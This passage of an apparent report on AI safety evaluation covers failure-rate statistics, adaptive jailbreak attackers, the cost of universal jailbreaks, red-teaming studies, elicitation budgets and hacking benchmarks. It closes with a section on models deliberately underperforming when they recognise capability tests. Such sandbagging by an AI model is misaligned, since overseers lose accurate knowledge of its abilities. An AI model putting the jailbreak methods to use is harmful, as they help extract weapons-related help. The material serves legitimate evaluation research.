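- the unit of a trial, the exact number of trials and the exact number of failures
- the number of answers per prompt and the correlation within families
- the upper bound, with and without an adjustment for that correlation
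- the procedure's success rate against a positive control, and an estimate or limit for its success rate against an acceptable model
- the likelihood ratio, the threshold it had to meet and the strongest claim that follows

For the clean test with 52 families, the claim might read, "The failure rate on prompts of this kind is below 0.82% with 95% confidence, assuming a correlation of 0.1 within families." The likelihood ratio would show that the test can hardly distinguish a rate of 0.1% from 0.05%. If the rate that matters is probably below p_min, Kaur wants the developer to say that no feasible test of this kind can certify the model, and to name the evidence it relies on instead.

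Developers have most of these figures when a test ends but rarely publish them. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from 2023 to 2025, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and trials, and none reported with the information about correlation needed to interpret it.

### The precedent from reliability engineering

Aviation engineers faced the same limit decades ago. Regulators wanted the most critical aircraft systems, which increasingly depended on software, to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how much testing it would take to demonstrate such a rate. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight runs for about ten billion hours between failures. Seeing one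 failure would take more than a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

Butler and Finelli also considered two shortcuts. One is to fix faults as testing reveals them and extrapolate the improvement. In data from an earlier experiment, each fix made the next fault harder to find. If the trend for one program had continued, reaching the required reliability would have meant removing 23 faults, and the last would have taken about 340,000 years to appear.

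The other shortcut is redundancy. Three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in ten billion hours. But suppose some inputs are hard for all three versions, and two fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and engineers who assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300. In an experiment with 27 versions and a million inputs, joint failures were far more common than independence predicted. A developer who multiplies the failure rates of a model's refusals and a separate filter also assumes that the failures are independent.

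Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approached the problem through failure-free operation. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a system that has run for a time t₀ without failing has a chance of

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

of surviving a further time t. The chance of lasting as long again is therefore 50%, and an even chance of a billion more hours requires a billion hours of perfect operation first. Applied to a language model, 1,000 clean trials would give a deployment of 100,000 similar requests about a 1% chance of passing without a failure.

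That figure depends on how one represents ignorance. Another standard choice takes the square root of the fraction, which raises the 1% to 10%. Neither figure is reassuring, and Littlewood and Strigini argue that no such choice can close a gap of several orders of magnitude. An observer can be very highly confident after a feasible test only if they were already that confident before it.

Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining a developer's track record with clean tests helps justify such confidence, but not dramatically. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, the same kind of reasoning gives the next product an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of success. Eight safe models in a row would give the ninth a 90% chance of being safe, and only if it resembled the others in every way that matters.

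The best-known objection to this pessimism is that airliners rarely crash. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, took a failure rate of one in 10,000 hours, about the best that realistic testing can demonstrate, and applied it to 100 critical systems per aircraft across the world's airliners. That rate would cause around 500,000 fatal accidents a year, but the actual number from all causes was about 40, so the software was evidently much more reliable than tests could show.

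Bishop attributes some of the difference to repair. Engineers can correct a software fault in every aircraft once it has shown itself, and most dangerous failures don't cause an accident because pilots and backup systems intervene. If there are N dangerous faults, each failure leads to a successful fix with probability p_fix, and each failure causes an accident with probability p_acc, then the expected number of accidents over the fleet's lifetime is at most

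N × p_acc / p_fix,

provided the fleet stays grounded during each repair. With one fault, a 10% chance of a fix and a 0.1% chance of an accident, this comes to ten failures and 0.01 accidents, however often the software fails. Allowing the fleet to fly during a three-month repair roughly doubles the number. The price is that early passengers may face a higher risk than later ones, and Bishop acknowledges that certification bodies don't accept the argument.

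This argument applies only partly to AI models. A developer can add a safeguard after a failure and update every copy it hosts, but it has to notice the failure first, and it can't recall open weights. The argument also depends on most failures being survivable, because a catastrophic first failure may leave no chance to learn from it.

Another option is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Any further reliability had to come from separate protection.

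Cheaper computing has also weakened the original argument. Butler and Finelli had already made an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and run through tests quickly. In *“Validation of ultra-high dependability…” – 20 years on* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini agreed that much longer simulated tests had become feasible, and said they had never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. Cheaper computing helps with testing language models even more than with testing aircraft software, since developers can run thousands of copies at once. But a model that answers billions of requests a day needs a far lower failure rate per request.

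Littlewood and Strigini added that as tests get longer, doubts about the equipment become more important than the number of trials. For a language model, the equipment includes the judge and the software that runs the test. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a fault in either would stop the test from ever registering a failure. An unsafe model then has at least a 1% chance of a clean result however many prompts the evaluator sends, so a clean result cannot raise the odds that the model is safe by more than a factor of 100. Once a test is large enough, an hour spent checking it against a positive control is more useful than another million prompts.

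## Attackers who learn, and the cost of a first success

SABER and similar methods forecast what happens when an attacker repeats one attack many times. Real attackers can read each refusal and change the next prompt. When they do, the number of attempts is a poor measure of effort.

An attacker who learns from failed attempts can need far fewer of them. A combination lock with four dials of ten digits each has 10,000 combinations, and someone trying them in random order needs about 5,000 tries on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, 40 tries are always enough. The number of combinations is the same, but a failed try now reveals part of the answer. A model's refusal can also give an attacker useful information.

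To allow for learning, let p_j be the chance that attempt j succeeds when all the earlier ones have failed. The chance of at least one success in N attempts is then

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N).

Suppose two attackers both start with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt. One sends random variations and stays at 0.1%, which gives a 9.5% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. The other is an expert who learns from each refusal, multiplying the chance per attempt by 1.05 each time. The expert has a 93% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Over the first ten attempts, the two chances are only 1.0% and 1.3%, so a short test would hardly distinguish the attackers.

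An attacker can also run out of ideas, in which case p_j falls, and the first ten attempts don't show whether it will rise or fall. To find out what a learning attacker can achieve, an evaluator has to include one in the test, as CAISI did when its red teamers developed new attacks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Hours, money and skill

An adaptive campaign takes skill, working hours, and money for model access and computing. Cost to first success is the average effort a particular kind of attacker spends to succeed once. If campaigns are independent, and each takes effort c and succeeds with probability p, the cost to first success is c/p.

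If a $500 campaign has a 10% chance of success, an attacker will spend an average of $5,000 to succeed once. But one in ten attackers succeeds on the first campaign, and about half succeed within seven, after spending at most $3,500.

The measure allows for learning because it counts everything the attacker spent, even if the chance of success changed along the way. But each campaign is only one trial, so a precise estimate requires many campaigns, which is expensive.

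The cost also depends on what counts as success. A single harmful answer usually costs less to get than a universal jailbreak, which works on most requests in a harm domain, but an attacker can reuse the jailbreak. Someone who spends $5,000 finding one and uses it for 500 requests pays $10 per request.

### Single prompts and conversations

The simplest way to give an attacker a chance to learn is to let the conversation continue after a refusal. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026), of Cisco's security research team, compared this with single prompts for 15 closed models. They used 2,006 single prompts per model, 30,090 in all, and 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, where the attacker could adapt from turn to turn. The table gives the success rates for eight of the 15 models.

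| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

GPT-5.4 looks almost as robust as Claude Opus 4.5 on single prompts but fails more than twice as often in conversations. According to Help Net Security, an earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models found failure rates two to ten times higher in conversations than on single prompts.

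The Nova models did much worse on single prompts than in conversations, and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest conversation rate of all 15 models. Learning can't explain this, because if both tests opened with the same prompts and counted any success, an attacker who could continue would do at least as well as one who had to stop. The two tests must therefore differ in their requests, their opening prompts or their way of counting. The same differences may account for part of the rise in the other models, so the 22 extra points for GPT-5.4 don't measure the value of learning alone. Conley and Chang describe their design as comparative rather than causal.

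The conversation rate is the share of attacks that succeeded. Each conversation contained about five attacks on average, so the share of conversations with at least one success could be much higher. Attacks in the same conversation are unlikely to be independent. With about 97 conversations per model, a rate of 25% has a margin of error of roughly nine percentage points if each conversation counts as one trial, compared with four if each attack does. Even with the wider margin, GPT-5.4's conversation rate is far above its single-prompt rate.

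An average over conversations can also understate how often an attacker who learns will succeed. Conley and Chang grouped most of their attacks into five families of conversational strategy. Averaged over all models, each family succeeded between 20% and 30% of the time. Within each family, however, success rates on the most and least exposed models differed by 80 to 89 percentage points. An attacker who learns which family works best on a given model can keep using it, and will do better than the model's average suggests.

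All these results are for models without the filters and instructions of a finished product. A single setting can also matter a lot. Turning on reasoning halved the conversation rate for Grok 4.1 Fast, as its two rows show.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) warns that calling a model safer than its predecessor means only that it scored better on tests someone built. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company's argument against single-prompt tests, which is that people extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. Business Standard adds that questions can look harmless individually even when the whole conversation reveals a plan to target vulnerable people.

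Anthropic recommends having a second model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers. The tested model fails if it responds inappropriately at any point. Under this rule, more turns give the model more chances to fail, much as more attempts (N) do, so two failure rates are comparable only if the conversations were equally long and the simulated users equally skilled.

### What a universal jailbreak costs

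*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports what a success costs, which a conversation rate doesn't measure. The group, from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, tested four leading models in July 2026 in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

The study used 67 known attack techniques, mostly from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A computer drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red teamer put together another 500 by hand. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in a domain.

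Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers tested in three stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least half, they tried it on 24 others, and if it succeeded on at least half of those, they tried it on the full 72.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks |
|---|---|---|
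| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

On Gemini 3.1 Pro, an attacker drawing random combinations would need to try about 56 to find a universal jailbreak, while one drawing from the expert's list would need to try about two. The expert didn't adapt the attacks to any model's answers, so this gap comes from experience gained before the test. Random and expert attacks tended to succeed in the same domains. On the two weaker models, random search was therefore a good guide to the domains where an expert would do best, but it predicted the expert's success rate poorly.

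The judge probably made these counts too low. An answer had to pass all three of its automated checks to count as a success. On 600 answers labelled by human reviewers, the judge missed 23.6% of the real successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. With those error rates, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology, the judge missed a third of the real successes, so even a perfect attack would score about 67% on average. The misses can't have been spread evenly, because ten expert attacks passed the 75% mark in biology on the older Grok 4.3. But a domain with no universal jailbreaks may still have contained some very effective attacks.

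To turn such results into dollars, Timm and colleagues imagine an attacker who works through the combinations in random order. The attacker screens each one on eight requests and drops it if it succeeds on fewer than half. The survivors face a longer test of 103 requests, which is enough to distinguish a true success rate of 85% from one of 75% with reasonable reliability. The attacker stops at the first combination that passes. The expected cost is

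cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × V/W × R.

- c is the average price of one attempt, in fees to the model's provider.
- s is the average chance that a combination passes the screen, so the square brackets contain the expected number of attempts per combination.
- V is the number of combinations tested, and W is the number expected to pass both the screen and the longer test. V/W is how many the attacker works through before one passes.
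- R is a correction for near-duplicates. It is 1 if the successful attacks are all different and larger if they are variants of one idea.

Suppose an attempt costs $0.30, 10% of combinations pass the screen, and one in 50 passes both tests. The attacker makes 17.5 attempts per combination on average, which costs $5.25, and spends about $263 on 50 combinations. With an R of 1.2, the total is $315.

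The correction R is debatable. If an attacker draws at random, the wait for the first success depends only on how many combinations work, however similar they are. R makes more sense as an allowance for attackers who don't have this pool, since a model with ten separate weaknesses is more exposed than one with ten versions of the same weakness.

Over all five domains, the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In single domains, the calculated cost was $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, except in biology, where the random search found nothing on either model. This may be partly because the providers blocked most plainly worded biology requests before the model could answer.

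An attacker who skipped the screen and put every combination through the longer test would pay roughly five to eleven times these prices. The models ranked in the same order under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

The amounts also leave out the labour of building FAR.AI's software, because they are for an attacker who already has it, and the years of practice behind the expert's list. The researchers did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate, so $58 buys answers that look usable but may not give real help with a weapon.

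### When the search finds nothing

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, W is zero, so the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues instead apply the rule of three. If none of 1,000 random combinations is universal, the share of universal ones in the pool is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. An attacker drawing from the same pool should then expect to try at least 333 combinations to find a universal one, which the researchers estimate would cost $14,200.

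This figure is a lower bound that depends on how many combinations the evaluator tried. It equals a third of the calculated cost of trying all 1,000. If the researchers had tried 2,000 and again found nothing, the bound would have doubled, although the models would have been no safer. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same $14,200 entry in biology because the same search produced the same result for both.

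If just under 0.3% of combinations were universal jailbreaks, a pool of 100 million would still contain almost 300,000 of them. And since the bound applies to an average cost, some attackers would succeed for less. At a share of 0.3%, an attacker who spent a tenth of the $14,200 would have an almost 10% chance of finding one.

The exact figure is also somewhat doubtful. Timm and colleagues report the same $14,200 for an attacker who screens and for one who doesn't. By their formula, the attacker who screens would make only eight attempts on most combinations, compared with 103 for the other, so the bound for the attacker who screens should be far lower.

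The most important limit is the choice of attacks. Timm and colleagues left out every method that repeatedly queries the target and adapts to its answers, because such a search is too expensive to run for hundreds of attacks. They note that these methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The $14,200 is therefore a bound for an attacker who doesn't learn, and it could be far too high for one who does. For this reason, they present their standard as a minimum, which can show that a model is weak against known attacks but not that it is secure.

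### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, lets its experts adapt and records how long they take. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. According to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the effort was the time red teamers took to find a universal jailbreak. Davies (2025), who works at the institute, gives the times as about 10 minutes and 7 hours in *State of Jailbreaks*. The institute's experts had found vulnerabilities in every system they tested.

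Seven hours is a large improvement, but one determined person with the right skills could still manage it. Those skills are harder to price than the time. At a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, seven hours of expert work would cost $1,400, but someone without the experts' training might need months or never succeed.

The improvement is probably real, but its true size could be well above or below 40-fold. If each figure came from one campaign, and the chance of success per hour was constant within a campaign, two equally robust models would appear to differ by a factor of at least 40 about 5% of the time by luck alone. If the same experts attacked the newer model second, they brought more experience to it, which would make the measured improvement too small.

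The time an expert needs to break a model's safeguards also varies within a single generation of models. Davies reports about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Developers have put much of their effort into biological safeguards, so the time needed to break them is a poor guide to how well the rest of the model is protected. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance, so evaluators can't assume that a more capable model takes longer to break.

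### Automated red teamers

Developers are training models to attack other models, partly because experts' time is scarce. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* describes a system that OpenAI built by having one model attack several others over many rounds. The attacker learned to find weaknesses while the others learned to resist. OpenAI focused on prompt injection.

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red teamers by repeating a 2025 exercise in which people had looked for weaknesses in an earlier version of GPT-5. GPT-Red was better at finding effective attacks than the humans had been. Comparing their costs would also require knowing how many hours and how much computing power each used.

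Human testers are still needed despite GPT-Red's success. The system is weak at attacks that use images and at attacks that need a back-and-forth conversation, which people handle easily. OpenAI says people still find attacks that GPT-Red misses. The company combines the two partly by giving GPT-Red an attack that a person discovered and having it try many variations to find the most effective one.

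OpenAI also reports that more than 90% of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked against GPT-5 and fewer than 23% against GPT-5.6. The company had trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, so much of this drop may reflect the model learning to resist GPT-Red's attacks in particular. The drop is weaker evidence about how well GPT-5.6 resists attackers who use other methods.

An evaluator's spending on such a system is also a poor guide to how much outsiders must spend on an attack. OpenAI's researchers worked on GPT-Red for more than a year with very large computing resources, and they doubt that anyone could easily copy it. Yet MIT Technology Review reports that an unconnected team in a public red-teaming contest found an attack very similar to one of GPT-Red's new ones around the same time.

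Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a more demanding human benchmark. In February 2026, the company set a goal of building an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty combined. A bug bounty pays outsiders for the weaknesses they report. The goal covered the classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons.

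Anthropic built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the bounties it had run on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September. In October, it declared its goal for the system complete. It had set the goal because it might need to stop attackers more sophisticated than a bug bounty can simulate, including large state-sponsored teams. Matching the bounty hunters gives the company a stronger test than before, but it doesn't establish how long such a team would need to get past the classifiers.

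## Effort needed to reveal dangerous capabilities

The effort needed to jailbreak a model measures how well its safeguards hold. The harm a jailbreak could do depends on what the model can do without those safeguards. Too little effort makes weak safeguards look strong, and it also makes a capable model look incapable in a capability test. A developer who trusts the capability result may then decide that the model needs few safeguards.

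Tests of safeguards are easy to confuse with tests of capability. A refusal is a result in a safeguards test, but in a capability test it is closer to missing data. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave several models 39 hacking challenges, three times each. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 times before using any tools, so it scored 0%. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 times and scored 9.4%. After OpenAI had verified the researchers' account, Sol scored 87.2% on the same challenges. Other things may have changed between the two dates, but the 9.4% score clearly did not measure Sol's hacking ability.

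### The elicitation gap

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's test score and the score that a capable user could get from the same model. If s(B, e) is the expected score with a budget B per task and a set-up e, the gap is

s(B_user, e_user) − s(B_test, e_test).

The gap depends on which user the evaluator has in mind, and is usually larger for a state agency than for a hobbyist. It has several sources:

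- *Token limits.* An agent that reaches its limit halfway through a task fails, even if it was on the way to a solution.
- *Number of attempts.* An agent that succeeds one time in ten will usually fail a single attempt.
- *Tools and scaffolding.* Scaffolding, also called a harness, is the software that runs the model's commands and decides how much of its earlier work it can still see.
- *Prompting.* A model may stop at its first answer unless the prompt invites it to check the answer or try another approach.
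- *Fine-tuning.* Further training on examples can teach a model to use unfamiliar tools, or remove its habit of refusing.

Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, but outside evaluators often can't do the same with a closed one. The experiments below vary the budget and the set-up without retraining the model, so even their highest scores may be too low.

### Token budgets in hacking tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses two kinds of hacking test. In its narrow tasks, an agent has to find a hidden string in a vulnerable system. Its cyber ranges are simulated networks, where an attack takes dozens of steps.

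In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular gave agents much larger token budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and agents solved about 8% of its narrow tasks only after the first 10 million. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's illustration, a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is 5.4 points per doubling, and at the same pace the model would need about 650 million tokens to reach 50%. The trend must eventually level off, since a success rate can't exceed 100%.

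Attempts under the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model, which is little for a developer or a government. But the cost rises quickly with longer tasks and more repeats.

The Last Ones, a range with 32 steps, would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A test with a limit of 10 million tokens would therefore have recorded no completed attacks.

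AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that, with up to 100 million tokens, Claude Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still making progress at the token limit. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version finished in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the improvement could be luck. The later version also finished a second range, which the earlier version had never finished, in 3 of 10 attempts.

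The ranges are easier than many real networks because they have no active defenders and the agent isn't penalized for setting off alarms. An intruder who needs 100 million tokens to get through a monitored network gives its defenders more time to notice, so the top of the curve may overstate what the same budget would achieve there.

AISI also expresses results as a time horizon, which is how long a task can be, in expert working time, for a model to complete it with a given reliability. For the best models, the horizon at 80% reliability rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is less certain and probably involves some extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, according to the description AISI gave when reporting the Mythos Preview results.

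A token limit affects the horizon so strongly because longer tasks need more tokens, so the limit cuts them off first. Using the lower budget, AISI had estimated that horizons doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, a sevenfold difference corresponds to about 13 months of progress. The estimated rate also depends on the budget. For models released over the past year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, because newer models gain more from the extra tokens.

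AISI nevertheless keeps the 2.5-million limit for its long-run trend. The limit makes new results comparable with old ones, and without it the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Even under the limit, Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks every time. An evaluator can't learn more about such a model by raising the budget on this suite and needs harder tasks instead.

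### What more money bought

Token prices differ between models, so Kassianik and colleagues measured budgets in dollars. Their hacking challenges came from Cybench, a collection drawn from professional competitions. Agents had a command line and Python, could submit up to three answers, and usually had a limit of $2.10 per attempt. For comparison, the researchers also tested defensive work, in which agents searched computer logs to answer 31 questions about two simulated security incidents. The budgets for this work also had to cover paid lookups of outside information.

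To measure the effect of a smaller budget, the researchers reused the finished attempts and counted any that had spent more than $0.80 as failures. The scores under the original and $0.80 limits come from the same attempts, so luck can't explain the difference between them. The agents didn't know their budgets, so they would presumably have behaved the same way up to that point under a real $0.80 limit. However, an agent that knew it had little money might have worked more economically. The method also can't show what would happen above the original limit.

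| Model | Hacking, $0.80 | Hacking, full budget | Defence, $0.80 | Defence, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |

In the hacking test, the extra money raised Opus 4.8's score by 18.8 percentage points, DeepSeek v4 Flash's by 10.3 and GPT-5.5's by 2.6, as GPT-5.5 had solved most challenges cheaply. Because the gains differed, an evaluator who could afford only the low limit couldn't correct for it by adding the same amount to every score. A fourth model, DeepSeek v4 Pro, appeared to gain nothing, but its original limit was $0.75, so it could never have spent more than $0.80.

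Defensive scores depended less on money. To test this directly, the researchers doubled DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20, and its score rose from 73.0% to 73.9%, with a 95% interval of −4.9 to +6.9 points for the change. They think the agent often spent extra money on more searches after it had already missed the important clue.

The test itself may also have made a larger budget appear to matter less. With the higher limit, 14 of Flash's 93 attempts reached a separate limit of 250 messages, after which more money could not help. The questions are also old and public. Opus 4.8 scored 50% when given only the questions and no logs, which suggests that it remembered some of the answers, and an agent needs hardly any budget to give an answer it remembers.

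### When a larger budget changes little

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) compared six models on five benchmarks outside hacking. The researchers raised the token limits, let agents replace old parts of a long conversation with a summary, and allowed repeated answers. The table gives the average gain from the highest commonly used budget to the budget they tested.

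| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Tested budget, tokens | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

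The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the comparison starts from their usual budgets, which were already large. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%.

HealthBench is a better counter-example, since using more than 600 times as many tokens barely improved the results. Nearly every attempt ended because the model kept giving the same answer, not because it had run out of tokens. AISI suggests that a larger budget helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit, and a model has no such check in a medical conversation.

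But even on HealthBench, scores rose when McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total number of tokens among ten separate attempts and counted only the best. The share of conversations with at least a middling score rose from 50% to 78%, though a real user would benefit only if they could recognise the best answer. On FrontierMath, dividing the tokens this way made little difference on average, and it lowered the scores of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. An evaluator who tries only one long attempt, or only many short ones, may therefore underestimate what the model can do with the same budget.

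A curve can also appear to flatten while it is still rising. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr recalls that scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks from the nonprofit METR, seemed to its researchers to level off slightly between 12 and 20 samples, but kept rising with more data.

### Two examples from outside safety

The next two results show how much a score can depend on the set-up or the budget, though neither comes from a safety test.

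ARC-AGI-3 tests agents on unfamiliar games that they have to work out without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports two scores for the same model. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

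The run with the higher score also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. The two runs used different levels of reasoning effort, but the gap remained when both harnesses were tested at maximum effort, where the Standard harness scored 62.7% and the other scored 98.6%. At low effort, they scored 17.5% and 98.0%. An evaluator with only the Standard harness could have raised reasoning effort to the maximum and still missed more than a third of the possible score.

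Before Astra's release, OpenAI had complained about this in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes how retaining reasoning and condensing conversations affected GPT-5.6 Sol's scores. OpenAI has an obvious interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support its point. ARC Prize still uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms, but the better harness is the relevant one for estimating what a malicious user could do, because that user is free to choose it.

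The other example concerns open problems posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI reports giving a pre-release version of Astra one attempt at each of 68 problems, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two. After further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups, it had solved five at least once.

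All four solutions to the three additional problems cost more than $300, from $363 to $1,384, so the original limit would have ruled them out however often Epoch AI had repeated the test. But Epoch AI could not have known in advance which problems could be solved with a larger budget, and the 172 attempts at the other 63 problems all failed. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original test, or roughly $67,000 more for each additional problem solved.

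Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, more than the five, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI.

### How much elicitation is enough

AISI now tests models at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks, and reports how the results change with budget. McFadyen and colleagues recommend the same, and add that comparisons between models need matched budgets and a full description of the set-up. METR (2026) also treats a score as a function of spending, and generally draws the curve as flattening sooner for AI agents than for humans.

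AISI is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the hardest tasks a model can solve have stopped getting harder as the budget grows. McFadyen and colleagues use a related check on the average score. If y(B) is the score in percentage points at budget B, the growth rate at the limit is

g = [y(limit) − y(limit/2)] / log₁₀ 2.

The growth rate, g, is the number of percentage points a model's score rises per tenfold increase in token budget, and growth counts as weak if g is below 1. Suppose a model scores 40.0% with 25 million tokens and 40.6% with 50 million. Its g is 2.0, so the test may have stopped too early even though the curve looks flat. On AISI's narrow hacking tasks, all ten models still had a g above 1 at 50 million tokens.

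Irregular's preferred guide is the cost per success, which is equivalent to a jailbreaker's cost to first success. In an invented example, a $2 limit produces 4% success at an average cost of $2 per attempt, or $50 per success. A $10 limit produces 40% at an average of $8, or $20 per success. A $50 limit produces 50% at an average of $30, or $60 per success. The $10 limit has the lowest cost per success, and AISI recommends looking for this minimum. It is useful for estimating what an attacker would pay, but it is a poor place to stop when looking for the worst a model can do, because a well-funded attacker with one valuable target might pay for the successes that appear only between $10 and $50.

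Even a thorough test can become out of date without any change to the model, because users find better prompts and tools after release and falling prices let more people afford large budgets. Developers can allow for this with a safety margin, which means acting at a capability level below the one that would be dangerous. AISI's published list of practices includes no fixed margin, but its figures show how an evaluator could calculate one.

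Suppose a developer considers a 40-hour time horizon dangerous, and a low-budget test understates the horizon by a factor of seven, as the 2.5-million limit did. The developer should then act when the low-budget test shows about 6 hours, or about 3 hours if better tools could double the horizon before the next test. The developer should also remeasure the factor regularly. Newer models tend to gain more from large budgets, so a factor measured on last year's models would probably be too small.

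### Models that underperform on purpose

All these methods assume that the model is trying to succeed. A model might recognise a capability test and fail deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. More attempts may not reveal the hidden ability. Suppose a model could solve a task half the time but deliberately fails whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises the test in 90% of attempts, independently each time, it succeeds in 5% of them, and ten attempts have a 40% chance of at least one success. But if something in the task always lets the model recognise the test, it fails every time and its budget curve stays flat at zero, like that of a model without the ability.

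Evaluators can see refusals such as Fable 5's in the record, but they may not be able to tell a deliberate mistake from a genuine one. Fine-tuning on correct solutions may recover a hidden ability, but a large improvement could also mean the training taught the model something new. Evaluators can check the method on a positive control, which is a model trained to hide an ability it is known to have.

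## The argument that low-budget evaluation is optimistic

Too few attempts, too few tokens and too little skill all tend to make a model look safer or weaker than it is. Feng and colleagues state the general conclusion plainly: testing with one attempt or only a few "underestimates real-world risk". This sounds almost too obvious to need an argument, but it rests on four premises:

1. Adding attempts to a fixed procedure never lowers the chance of at least one success.
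2. Attackers and users together will put in more effort than the evaluator did.
3. Readers take the small-budget figure for the risk in deployment.
4. Errors that make a model look worse than it is don't cancel the gap.

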